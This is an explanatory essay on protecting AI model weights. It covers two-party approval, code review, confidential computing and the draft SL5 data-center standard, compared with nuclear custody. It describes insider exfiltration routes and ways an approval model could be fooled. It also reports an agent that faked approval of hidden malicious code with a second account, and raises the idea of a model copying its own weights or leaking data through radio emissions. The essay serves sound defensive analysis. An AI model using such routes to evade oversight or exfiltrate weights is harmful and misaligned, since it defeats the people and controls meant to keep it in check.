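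If one request in 100 were a test, the company in the example would run about 500 tests a year. If approvers refused 400 of them, the company could estimate that they catch 80 percent of bad requests, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. That estimate would hold only for attacks that resemble the tests. The tests would also help approvers stay alert, since each approver would see a test about every ten working days instead of one real attack in 40 years.

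### Access without a request

The approval system does not protect weights from people who can bypass it. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some existed. A typical exception might be an account that lets the engineer on call fix an outage without waiting for a colleague. An attacker who learns of such an account does not need to deceive an approver. Exceptions would be safer if each had an owner and an expiry date, and every use alerted a second person.

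Standing access to weights has also lasted longer than the 2023 post might suggest. That post described a design in which nobody has persistent access to critical systems. In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security, reassigning about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic reported that the effort reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It published no counts, and the NSA audit shows why a reduction is hard to assess without a baseline.

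Two-party control is harder to apply to service accounts, which belong to software instead of a person. When demand rises at three in the morning, a program has to load the weights onto more servers and cannot wait for two people to approve it. If a company loads a model 500 times a week, almost all of those loads will happen without a human request.

Two people can still approve the program. They would check which file it reads, which machines it may send the file to and what can trigger it. After that, the program runs without further approval, and the company also has to control who can log in as the service account and who can change the program.

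An engineer who has no access to model weights can still expose them by changing a program that does. Suppose the engineer maintains a nightly backup job that is allowed to read every folder on a storage system, and adds one line that also copies the backups to a test-data folder that several hundred people can read. That night the job copies the weights there. The engineer never requested access to the weights, and the access log shows only the backup job reading files as usual.

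Anthropic has technical controls that stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. These controls would block a copy to the engineer's private account, but perhaps not a copy to a less protected folder inside the perimeter. To catch the second kind of copy, someone reviewing the new line would have to realize that the backup includes weights.

### Code review as a second gate

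Code review is part of weight custody. For code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires additional reviews of some changes and makes particular teams responsible for critical parts. Engineers must also sign each change cryptographically, which makes it harder to submit a change under a colleague's name.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that people reviewed the large majority of the nontrivial code used directly in developing models or running its infrastructure, but only some of its research code. This gap matters because research code may legitimately need to read model weights. A program for studying how a model works might read the entire weights file, and a few extra lines could copy it elsewhere.

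Automatic tests catch some of what reviewers miss. If two machines should never exchange data, for example, a test can try to send data between them after each change. The test checks the result, so it works even when the change looked innocent. But someone has to think of the rule first, and a test for forbidden connections will not catch misuse of a permitted one.

Claude also helps with the reviews. In 2025, Anthropic used it mainly for routine changes to less sensitive files and for rechecking small updates to changes that people had already approved. By February 2026, a Claude model was also comparing the stated purpose of proposed changes with their actual effects, mostly in infrastructure code. This comparison would be useful in the backup example, where an engineer who called the new line a speed improvement would have trouble explaining why it copied files.

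A dishonest engineer could submit harmless code, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then add a harmful line disguised as a small correction. A person should therefore probably review the final version of any code that can access model weights, however small the last edit.

### AI agents that ask for access

Anthropic's models use its internal systems. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it occasionally gave Mythos Preview "relatively sensitive internal access", which increased the risk of exposing sensitive data. By then, its use of autonomous agents had grown to a scale that, Anthropic later said, traditional access controls and monitoring "weren't built for".

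The physical security key offers some protection because a program cannot plug it in or touch it. But an employee can log in, get approval and then start an agent in the same session, which gives the agent all of the employee's access. The agent may then choose its own steps for hours, although the approver agreed only to what the employee planned to do. The job deletions on Anthropic's sensitive cluster began with one open-ended task.

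If each agent had its own identity, the approver could see that an agent was making the request, who had started it and what it was supposed to do. The approver would also have to be someone other than the person who started the agent. Otherwise one employee could tell an agent to request the weights and then approve the request, and the log would show two parties even though only one person was involved.

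An agent might also supply the second approval itself, since one agent with two accounts can satisfy a rule that counts accounts. rud.is reports that during tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent with internet access tried to insert hidden malicious code into a public software project. It put the code inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account that it controlled to make the change look approved. Anyone can register an account on that project, whereas an agent inside Anthropic would need a second employee's security key and approved laptop, which would be much harder to get.

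### Can a model be the second party?

A model could take over much of the approver's work. It can read all 200 requests in full at any hour, compare each justification with the employee's assigned tasks, and review the last request as carefully as the first. Its performance is also easier to test than a person's. In February 2026, Anthropic reported an early trial of a Claude model that checks records of coding sessions for harmful actions. The model flagged 91 percent of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, and between 98 and 100 percent of two smaller sets from outside researchers. Anthropic was much less positive about human users' review of commands.

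Those results come from coding sessions, many of them artificial, and may not apply to access requests. In real use, the same monitoring raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other models filtered and summarized the flags, and a researcher read about 20 full transcripts. An approval system that raised that many flags would need another system to resolve them, or people would learn to override it.

A determined attacker is also likely to do better than a fixed set of examples. A staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to rud.is. Anthropic has since fixed some of them. An attacker still has to reach a careless human approver to exploit them, but if a company uses one model for every approval, wording that fools it once may work every time. The attacker may also be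 able to practise on a public version of the same model. Because the model reads the justification, an attacker could hide instructions in it.

Anyone who can edit the approval model's instructions can influence its approvals. If the engineer who maintains that model can also request weights, that engineer may control both the request and the approval. To prevent this, the company would need two people to approve any change to the approval model or its settings.

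Another problem arises when the requester is also a model. One of the dangers Anthropic assessed in February was a model copying its own weights out of the company. If an agent had this goal, an approver running on the same weights might share it, or might find the agent's reasoning persuasive because it reasons the same way. A model from another developer would be more independent, but Anthropic would have to reveal sensitive details of its security to that model.

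Adding a model alongside the human approver is easier to defend than replacing the person. Suppose the person misses half of all bad requests and the model misses 9 percent. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 4.5 percent of bad requests. If the person stops reading requests because the model has already checked them, that figure rises to 9 percent. The person should therefore decide before seeing the model's verdict, and either one should be able to block the request.

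The model could decide alone on requests that would not let anyone read the weights, such as confirming a file's hash or restarting a server. The system should sort requests by what the access would allow, since a thief can write any justification. If only 20 of the 200 daily requests needed a readable copy, human approvers could spend 20 minutes on each of those and still use less than seven hours a day.

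## Encrypted weights that only approved hardware can unlock

Confidential computing could protect model weights when software loads them automatically, which two-party control does not cover. It runs software inside a protected area of a chip that the machine's operators cannot read. The weights stay encrypted everywhere else, and a key service releases the decryption key only to hardware that proves it is running approved software.

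*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), sets out a design for serving models this way. Anthropic described the work as research and gave the security of model weights as one of two main reasons for it. *OpenPcc* (2026), which covers several systems of this kind, notes that the design came without a deployable implementation. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* put the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such systems by mid-2027 at about 70 percent.

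### How the key reaches the chip

Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for large models. Their design instead confines the plaintext (unencrypted) weights to a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the operating system cannot read and where debugging tools do not work. The key gets there in six steps:

1. The company encrypts the finished weights with a data key, and encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the key service. It can then keep the encrypted file and the encrypted data key in ordinary cloud storage.
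2. A server starts the serving program in the protected environment. The hardware computes hashes of the program and of the software beneath it.
3. The hardware puts the hashes in a report and signs it. The report also contains a temporary public key that the serving program has just created.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with its list of approved software.
5. If they match, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the program that made the temporary key can read the reply, even though the message passes through a host machine that nobody has to trust.
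6. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected environment and starts answering users.

The signed report is the attestation, a cryptographic proof of which chip is running and with what software.

NVIDIA's current accelerators, the chips that do most of the computing for AI, support a version of this. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key into each chip during manufacture and never exposes it to software. A verification service checks a signed report on both the accelerator and the server's main processor before the operator sends any decryption keys. This check usually happens only once, at startup, so removing a program from the approved list doesn't stop servers that are already running it, which must be shut down separately.

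### Approving software instead of access

Under Anthropic's two-party control, one employee decides whether another may access the weights. With attested key release, a server can load the weights without a person approving it each time. People approve the list of allowed software and the policy on who or what may obtain the key, and machines enforce both whenever a server starts.

This leaves far fewer decisions, so each can get more attention. A company that loads a model 500 times a week makes 26,000 loads a year, and reviewing each for five minutes would take almost 2,200 hours. If the company changes its serving program twice a week and its key policy once a month, it has only 116 changes a year to approve. Two people could each spend four hours on every change, for a total of 928 hours.

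The saving disappears if the serving program changes many times a day. Pattern Labs and Anthropic think a well-designed program could work for many models and might not need frequent changes. But companies have a strong incentive to keep tuning this software, because a faster program serves more users on the same chips.

The key policy needs at least as much protection as the software list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the policy can, in effect, decrypt the weights. In their example, an intruder takes over a company's administrator account on Amazon's cloud service, finds the encrypted file and edits the policy to let themselves use the key. The intruder doesn't have to break encryption or fool a chip. The Minuteman launch centers had a similar weakness before 1977.

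Moving the key service to the company's own machines separates the key from the cloud account, but the company must then build the service itself, including the code that checks attestation reports. Another option is to run the key service inside a protected environment too, so that the key is created there and never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's two highest security levels as requiring this.

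Wherever the service runs, it should require signatures from at least two people, or a larger quorum, before accepting a change to the policy or the software list. Otherwise, one administrator could switch off the rule.

### A malicious change to the serving program

An engineer who maintains the serving program might try to use it to steal the weights. The program has to read the weights, and it can send data out because it answers users. The engineer could add a crash report that includes a block of weights and describe the change as help with debugging. At 100 megabytes per report, 20,000 reports would contain a whole two-terabyte model.

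The second approver has a good chance of catching a line in the source code that copies weights into a crash report. Hardly anything in the program should send weights outside the protected environment, so such a line is suspicious whatever its stated purpose. But an approver who read only the description would see a sensible debugging feature.

The engineer might instead leave the source code clean and tamper with the machine that turns it into a runnable program. The approver would then review clean code while the servers ran something else. To catch this, the approver can separately build the program from the reviewed code and compare the hashes of the two builds. The comparison works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same code always produces the same file. It also fails if both builds use the same corrupted tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration in which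 a build process downloaded its tools over an unprotected connection, where an attacker could have replaced them.

If the engineer skips approval and starts the altered program on a server, the program's hash will not be on the list, so the key service will not release the key. The engineer could ask to add the hash, but the second approver would find no reviewed code that produces it.

The engineer may find it easier to use an old version of the program. If the company fixed a security flaw in March but left the February version on the approved list, the engineer could start the February version, pass attestation and use the flaw to read the weights. This requires no new approval, so no second person gets a chance to object. Someone has to remove flawed versions from the list promptly, without waiting for a request.

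Reviewers could also be right to approve each piece of code and still miss an attack that combines the pieces. An accelerator runs a model as a long series of small operations, and a compromised host machine might arrange permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. Current hardware has no mechanism to prevent this, according to Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels. They suggest having the accelerator's built-in software check the order of operations, or joining small operations into larger ones that reviewers have verified as a whole.

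### A stolen file and a leaked key

A stolen encrypted file is like a nuclear weapon with a coded lock, because the thief cannot use it without a secret kept somewhere else. The lock's designers can limit the number of guesses, but nobody can do that for a stolen file, so its key has to be too long to guess. A 32-byte key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion values per second would need about 2 × 10⁵¹ years on average to find the right one.

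A thief would do better to keep the encrypted file until it can be decrypted, a strategy Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "harvest now, decrypt later". An intruder might break into the key service years later, or researchers might find a weakness in the encryption or build a quantum computer that can break it. The stolen model would lose commercial value as better ones appeared, but one that could help someone make a biological weapon would still be dangerous.

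If a thief copies a company's encrypted weights, the old key will still open the stolen copy even after the company re-encrypts its own files with a new one. Destroying the old master key and every backup keeps the stolen copy locked unless the thief already has the key or someone breaks the encryption. Since a company may never learn of a theft, it should replace and destroy keys on a schedule. Using different keys for different copies also limits how much a single leaked key can open.

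Encryption also does not prevent unauthorized use of the company's own servers. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview with an API key would have received the same answers if the model had been running on attested chips.

### What the hardware leaves exposed

NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators cannot protect weights by themselves. Thiergart and colleagues note that the accelerators' memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected environment in the server's main processor. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies an Intel or AMD processor with its own protected mode. Software on that processor usually encrypts data before passing it to the accelerator, so a flaw in either the processor or the accelerator could expose the weights.

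Thiergart and colleagues also write that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. NVIDIA's exclusion is somewhat narrower. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the design addresses "basic physical attacks", such as tapping the connection between two chips, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't* reports that researchers have published physical attacks that defeat protections of this kind. The cloud technician who can open a server without asking anyone is therefore still a danger, and the company still has to control who can touch the machines.

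Newer hardware closes some of these gaps. *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* describes a single protected environment that covers the processors, the accelerators and the links between them in a whole Vera Rubin rack. NVIDIA makes the rack's main processor, Vera, which supports confidential computing, unlike its predecessor, Grace. Customers therefore no longer have to trust Intel or AMD as well as NVIDIA, but protecting the weights still depends on a processor outside the accelerator. The racks have entered production, and *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

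AI companies use chips from several makers. Anthropic, for example, runs models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's. Google's chips did not yet support confidential computing when the newsletter writer elsiejang1 surveyed the field in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Attestation on some chips does not protect copies of the weights that a company loads onto others.

Outsiders cannot fully check NVIDIA's claims. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found the public information fragmented and incomplete. Only one component, a piece of driver software, was open source, and the researchers had to speculate about parts they could not test. An approver may be able to read every line of the serving program, but not the firmware (the chip's built-in software) that helps produce the attestation.

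### The price in speed and reliability

NVIDIA measured how much confidential computing slows its Blackwell Ultra accelerators when they run a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Output fell by 1 to 7.5 percent, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and their length. NVIDIA advertises 98 percent of normal performance, but only two of its 14 tests reached that figure, and the average loss was nearly 4 percent. A company with 100,000 accelerators would need about 4,200 more to make up a 4 percent loss.

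That overhead is modest for protecting a frontier model, if the figures are accurate. The company that sells the chips reported them after its engineers had optimized the software for this mode, and they cover serving a model but not training one.

The key service is also a single point of failure. If it goes down, or someone removes the wrong hash from its list, no new server can load the weights. Servers that already have the key can keep running, but the company cannot replace any that crash. A backup key service would reduce this risk but give an attacker a second place to look for the key. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline until someone needs it. This suits an archived model better than one whose servers start up throughout the day.

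### Research that needs the weights themselves

The 2025 design covers only inference, which is running a finished model. The weights normally exist as plaintext during training, before the company encrypts them, and an insecure backup from that stage would defeat all the later protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two remedies. The company could train inside a protected environment, or harden the training machines and destroy the plaintext weights once it has an encrypted copy.

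Research on a finished model is harder to accommodate. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, read the weights and sometimes change them. They typically write some code, look at the result and then write more. Thiergart and colleagues would prohibit this interactive coding in weight enclaves, the isolated systems that may use protected weights directly, and would require all code to be tested and signed before it runs there. Ten one-hour experiments, each based on the result of the last, now take a day or two. If each needed an approval that took one working day, they would take more than two weeks.

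NVIDIA's full protected mode turns off the performance counters that engineers use to find slow code in the serving software, because the counters could reveal what the chip is processing. A separate developer mode turns them back on. The key service should not release the key for protected weights to a chip in developer mode, and engineers could do most of their tuning on a less sensitive model.

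A company could approve a general program for interpretability research that measures or alters chosen parts of a model and returns only small results. Researchers could then vary their experiments without asking for a new approval each time. But a program flexible enough for most research might also let someone extract the weights piece by piece, and an unusual experiment would still need new code. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether strict checks on what an accelerator runs will be practical for training and interpretability.

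## The draft SL5 standard, two-person custody for AI data centers

Companies that encrypt their weights still have to control the rooms where chips use them. The draft SL5 standard sets rules for those rooms that closely resemble the Air Force's no-lone zones. It also caps how much data can leave over the network, so that a thief who wanted a full copy of the weights quickly would have to physically remove it.

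### RAND's five security levels

In its 2024 report, RAND sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources and defined a security level (SL) for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some custody measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, with monitoring of copies |
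| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by more than one person, and interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and supervised access for everyone |

At SL2, RAND advises companies to gather all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, because many other controls depend on this. Checkpoints are a likely gap, since existing standards do not adequately specify who may access them, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

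At SL3, RAND advises companies to reduce the number of people with authorized access. Some of its experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to something like the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND thought interfaces that prevent copying could ease the dispute.

The experts disagreed even more about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community.

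### A proposal with industry contributors

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. Thiergart (2025) described a group of around 40 people in *Security*, a conference talk that May. By March 2026, its technical track alone had 100. The group wants American AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of SL5, and companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it unless something changes.

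Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026 as a proposal they expect to revise significantly. They thank contributors including OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, a former security head of Google DeepMind and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. They caution that being listed does not necessarily mean a contributor endorses the draft, and that an employee's contribution does not commit the employer to the rules.

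The draft SL5 standard covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* instead recommends starting with current best practice and working up to defenses against states. Starting with defenses against states makes sense for a building or a chip design, which a company cannot easily change later, but it leaves many everyday controls for future versions.

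The SL5 draft is an overlay, a set of additions to the catalogue of security controls kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) scheduled a talk by Thiergart at a workshop on AI data center security, followed by a talk on a RAND standard for SL3. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's own draft, builds on security practice for supercomputers. NIST published it on July 27, 2026, and invited comments until September 25. An official American standard might therefore look quite different from the SL5 draft.

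### Two people in every secure room

Thiergart and colleagues would put all equipment that can reach protected weights in "Red Zones", rooms built to American intelligence standards for secret material. A Red Zone normally has no windows and allows no wireless devices. People enter through two interlocking doors with sensors that detect anyone who follows an authorized person in.

The draft requires at least two authorized people in a Red Zone at all times. It sorts a company's jobs into five sensitivity levels, and only people at the top level may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including outside technicians and staff at the second-highest level, must have a top-level escort throughout the visit, and someone must log everything they do.

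These rules are the draft's closest match to nuclear practice, but they leave a gap in how visitors are escorted. The Air Force requires a trained two-person team to escort an unqualified visitor, while the draft mentions one escort and does not make clear whether the escort and the visitor can count as the two authorized people. If they can, an escort could plant a device in front of a visitor who does not recognize it. The draft also does not say that the second person must understand the work, as the two-person concept requires, although it leaves many details to a separate document on the sensitivity levels.

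Escorts also require staff time. If a data center has ten three-hour technician visits a day, one escort per visit would occupy nearly four people for a full working day, and two per visit would occupy nearly eight.

Offices are a bigger problem. The draft places every location with access to the protected network inside a Red Zone, including remote offices such as those in San Francisco. Taken literally, this rule would require a company with 300 researchers on that network to put all of them at the top sensitivity level, which is meant for people with custody of the weights, or escort them all day. One escort could sit in a room with 20 researchers but could not monitor all 20 screens.

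A later version could set a lower requirement for offices where nobody can touch the machines that hold weights. The Energy Department similarly requires the closest watch over a nuclear weapon only when the weapon is in a vulnerable state.

### Designated custodians

The draft requires dual authorization for operations on weights, and at least one of the two people must be a designated custodian from the top sensitivity level. Anthropic's description of its own two-party control mentions only "a second party".

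The requirement reduces the number of pairs who could conspire. Two hundred employees form 19,900 possible pairs. If ten of the employees are custodians, only 1,945 pairs include at least one of them. Requiring two custodians would leave just 45 pairs, but work would stop whenever fewer than two were available.

A thief would then know whom to recruit. NIST's catalogue, from which the draft takes the rule, suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. With random assignment, a corrupt researcher could not count on getting a particular custodian, but could keep submitting requests until that custodian was assigned. The system should therefore send a repeated request back to the custodian who refused it.

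Thiergart and colleagues would enforce the rule either with approval software or by splitting a cryptographic secret between the two people. Splitting the secret is harder to bypass, because an administrator who can alter the approval software still lacks the other half.

Weight custodians should also have no control over the access logs, since a custodian can be the thief, as Whitworth was.

### Vetting without a government clearance

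Everyone in the draft's five levels would fill in a "Private SF-86", a questionnaire modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two levels, the company would also interview the applicant and their references. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and sooner if someone moved to a more sensitive job or monitoring raised a concern.

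Obligations also increase with each level. Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at the fourth must give notice of travel. Custodians face restrictions even after they leave the company. Like the nuclear reliability programs, the draft adds monitoring between screenings. Without it, an employee recruited by an adversary the day after a screening could steal for 13 months before the next one.

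RAND describes how a spy might pose as a campaigner for openness to recruit an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, so that the employee never knowingly agrees to help a foreign state. Walker similarly suggested to Whitworth that their buyers might be Israel or a private publisher. A questionnaire about foreign loyalties would be unlikely to identify someone vulnerable to this approach.

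Thiergart and colleagues list as their first open question whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. A company can consult only the sources the law allows, so it may never learn what an intelligence agency knows about an applicant. The draft suggests that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. It also leaves open how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would permit the monitoring.

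Nevo, the first author of RAND's report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that better screening may need exceptions to employment law, and points to the NRC's existing rules as a precedent.

### What happens inside a weight enclave

Each weight enclave, where isolated systems use the protected weights directly, must be in a single facility and may not connect directly to another enclave. The draft does not settle whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

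The ban on interactive coding there resembles the written procedure for work on a nuclear weapon, which allows only approved steps. Software can block an unapproved step automatically, whereas a nuclear technician's partner has to notice it.

The rules are looser outside the enclaves. Much of the draft is designed for a company whose models invent and run their own experiments. Those experiments could run without full human review on confined machines with few privileges elsewhere in the protected network. A researcher could test a new idea quickly on a small or less sensitive model, but any code that needs the protected weights would still have to wait for approval.

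The draft also guards against signals that could carry data out without a network connection. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that an advanced model might deliberately vary them to send a message. They propose enclosing the racks in shielding that reduces a signal by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of its original power.

Data too large to send over the enclave's network connection must travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive. The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" during the journey but doesn't list them. Nuclear custodians already use suitable ones, including serial numbers, signed handovers and inspection by the receiver. Here, the receiver could check the file's hash. The encryption key should travel separately so that a thief who takes the package doesn't also get the key.

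### The outbound bandwidth limit

Anthropic's 2025 limit on outgoing data was an early version of this control, which the company described as more experimental than its other new measures. To impose the limit, Anthropic first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which it said also made suspicious traffic easier to detect. It expected eventually to lower the limit until a thief would have great difficulty getting the weights out before someone noticed. It also said it might one day have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

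The SL5 draft starts with such a network and puts a further limit on each enclave. Hardware enforces this limit, so an intruder who takes over the software cannot raise it. The limit also works when nobody recognizes the theft, which is useful because, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, monitoring methods that work on office networks may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI data center.

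Sending two terabytes takes about 4.4 hours at one gigabit per second, but nearly five and a half years at one gigabyte a day, by which time the model would probably be long out of date.

The draft gives no figure for the cap and lists the right thresholds as an open question. A company would have to choose a cap that suits the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

The cap covers only the network. A courier who takes six hours to deliver a two-terabyte drive moves data at an average of about 740 megabits per second, thousands of times faster than a cap of one gigabyte a day allows. So the two-person rules are needed to stop people from leaving with drives. The cap also helps those rules work, because a thief in a hurry has to do something a second person can see.

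### Larger outputs and smaller weights

A low cap is practical only if a model's useful outputs are much smaller than its weights. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say a company would need other controls if it stopped being true.

The allowance is more than enough for text that people read. One gigabyte is about 170 million English words. If 1,000 researchers each read 50,000 words of output a day, they would use less than a third of the allowance.

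AI agents could send out far more data. If 10,000 agents each sent a million words a day out of the enclave, they would send 60 gigabytes a day in total, and the company would have to raise the cap or keep the agents' work inside. Serving customers would also require a much higher cap, but the draft does not allow public access to the protected network. A company that wanted to sell a protected model to the public would have to run it somewhere else, with weaker isolation.

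A thief can also shrink the weights. Converting them from 16 bits per number to four cuts a two-terabyte file to half a terabyte, usually with some loss of quality. The table shows the combined effect if the thief uses the entire allowance.

| Outbound limit | Time to send 2 terabytes | Time to send 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2,000 days | 500 days |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days | 50 days |
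| 60 gigabytes a day | 33 days | 8 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |

These are the shortest possible times because they assume the thief uses the whole allowance, which would block every legitimate output and attract attention. Using only a tenth of it would take ten times as long.

Running the same model in several enclaves weakens the protection. A thief who controlled ten of them could take a different tenth of the file from each and, at one gigabyte a day per enclave, would have all two terabytes in 200 days. The company would need a combined limit for all copies of a model as well as a limit for each enclave.

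Some information is too small for any practical cap to protect, such as a description of a new training method, which might fit in a few pages. The draft treats such research as worth protecting too.

### Narrowing the channel

The draft suggests several ways to work within a lower cap. A company could move systems that exchange a lot of data with the model into the enclave. It could discard the model's intermediate reasoning and send out only the answer, or combine many results into one summary. The protected model could also write a short plan for an experiment, and a weaker model outside the enclave could write the code.

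Ordinary compression also helps. A language model can compress text especially well because it can often predict the next word, so the sender needs to transmit only enough information to correct the predictions. The receiver needs the same model to decompress the text, so the company could use a less sensitive model for this and keep a copy outside the enclave. If this reduced the text to a tenth of its size, the company could lower the cap by the same factor.

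The company could also check that the outputs came from the model. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random. If the company sets the random numbers in advance, a trusted machine can regenerate a sample of the answers and see whether they match. Answers in which an intruder had hidden pieces of the weights would not match. If the company checked one answer in ten, an intruder who altered 100 answers would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of avoiding every check.

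Small rounding differences between chips would sometimes change a token without any tampering, and an intruder could exploit whatever mismatches the company tolerated. The channel would still be much smaller. An intruder free to choose each token from a vocabulary of 65,536 could hide 16 bits in it. If the checks let the intruder choose between two tokens only once in every 100 tokens, the intruder could hide one bit per 100 tokens, or 1,600 times less. The checking machine would need its own copy of the weights, so it would have to be in an enclave too.

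RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about rate limits in general. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work. Both groups could be right about different systems, because a cap suits an enclave that sends short answers to a few hundred researchers much better than one that serves millions of customers or exchanges data with another training site.

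### Training at more than one site

Companies may want to train a model across several data centers when one site cannot supply enough chips or electricity. The sites have to share their training results, usually by exchanging updates that can be about as large as the model. At one gigabyte a day, a single two-terabyte update would take 2,000 days to send, so under the draft it would have to be moved on a drive.

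Sites exchanging updates every ten seconds would do so 8,640 times a day, but with couriers they might manage only one exchange a day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their rule. They mention a speculative alternative that would use one exchange a day for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

Thiergart and colleagues would relax the rule if someone showed that a long-distance connection could withstand attack by a leading state. The draft already allows connections between sites outside the enclaves, but each must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that one manufacturer's mistake would not expose the traffic. It is easier to make two devices independent of each other than two human watchers. Thiergart's team still doubts that even several devices in a row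 would be enough to protect weights.

### Would the rules slow research too much?

RAND's experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Competition strengthens the objection because, as Nevo points out, a company that invests heavily in security while its rivals do not puts itself at a disadvantage.

Nevo and the Task Force both want companies and the government to prepare the buildings, hardware and procedures now, and to apply the strictest rules only when a model becomes important enough to need them. Nevo argues that having the option to apply those rules does not by itself slow AI progress. The draft's looser rules outside the enclaves are meant to limit the delay once a company applies the standard.

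The answer is convincing for the period before activation, though preparation is expensive. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the government own them and run them with private partners, as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories. The answer is weaker for the period after activation, because researchers would still have to wait for approved code and work in guarded rooms. A company in a close race would therefore have a strong reason to keep postponing the decision to activate.

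Staff new to the rules may also follow them badly. Nevo suggests small pilot facilities that run finished models, where staff could practise and designers could find mistakes before the large sites are built. Nevo also wants government teams to attack important AI systems every three months, sometimes using an employee's credentials. These exercises would show whether the second person in a Red Zone notices an attack.

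Waiting also carries a risk that practice cannot remove. If a company discovers that a model is dangerous and then takes six months to activate SL5, the weights have weaker protection during those months, when states have the most reason to steal them. The company would also have to find and delete every copy it had made under the old rules.

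## What the cases share, and where nuclear custody fails as a model for files

The draft SL5 standard applies rules for guarding warheads to rooms full of chips. How well they work there depends partly on how much a weights file resembles the objects nuclear custodians guard. The table compares the ten cases.

| Case | Object guarded | Can a thief copy it? | How often people use it | Whom the custodians fear | What a second person can see |
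|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person concept | Nuclear weapon | No | Seldom | A technician or guard with access | Each step of the work |
| Permissive action links | Weapon held near the front | No, but the code is easy to copy | Only in war | An ally, a captor or a rogue crew | Nothing, since the lock works without one |
| Minot flight | Warheads in storage | No | Seldom | No one, since the error was honest | The payload, through a small window |
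| Material accounting | Plutonium and uranium | No | Daily, in a working plant | An employee, or the plant's own government | Figures and signatures |
| Walker spy ring | Cipher keys | Yes | Daily | The custodian | A camera, or a key leaving the safe |
| NSA administrators | Secret documents | Yes | Constantly | The administrator | Commands that are hard to judge |
| Root key ceremony | A signing key | Only as an encrypted backup | About four times a year | Several dishonest insiders | Every step, on camera |
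| Anthropic's two-party control | Model weights | Yes | Constantly | Someone using a stolen account | The stated reason for a request |
| Confidential computing | Encrypted weights and their key | Yes, but the copy needs the key | Whenever a server starts | An intruder or a cloud administrator | Changes to software and key policy |
| Draft SL5 standard | Weights in an isolated enclave | Yes | Constantly | Spies from the most capable states | People and equipment in the room |

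Nobody can copy a warhead or a kilogram of plutonium, so after a theft the custodians can find that it is missing. Cryptographic keys are easy to copy, but they are small and their owner can replace them. Model weights are just as easy to copy, but they are large, in use all day and very expensive to replace.

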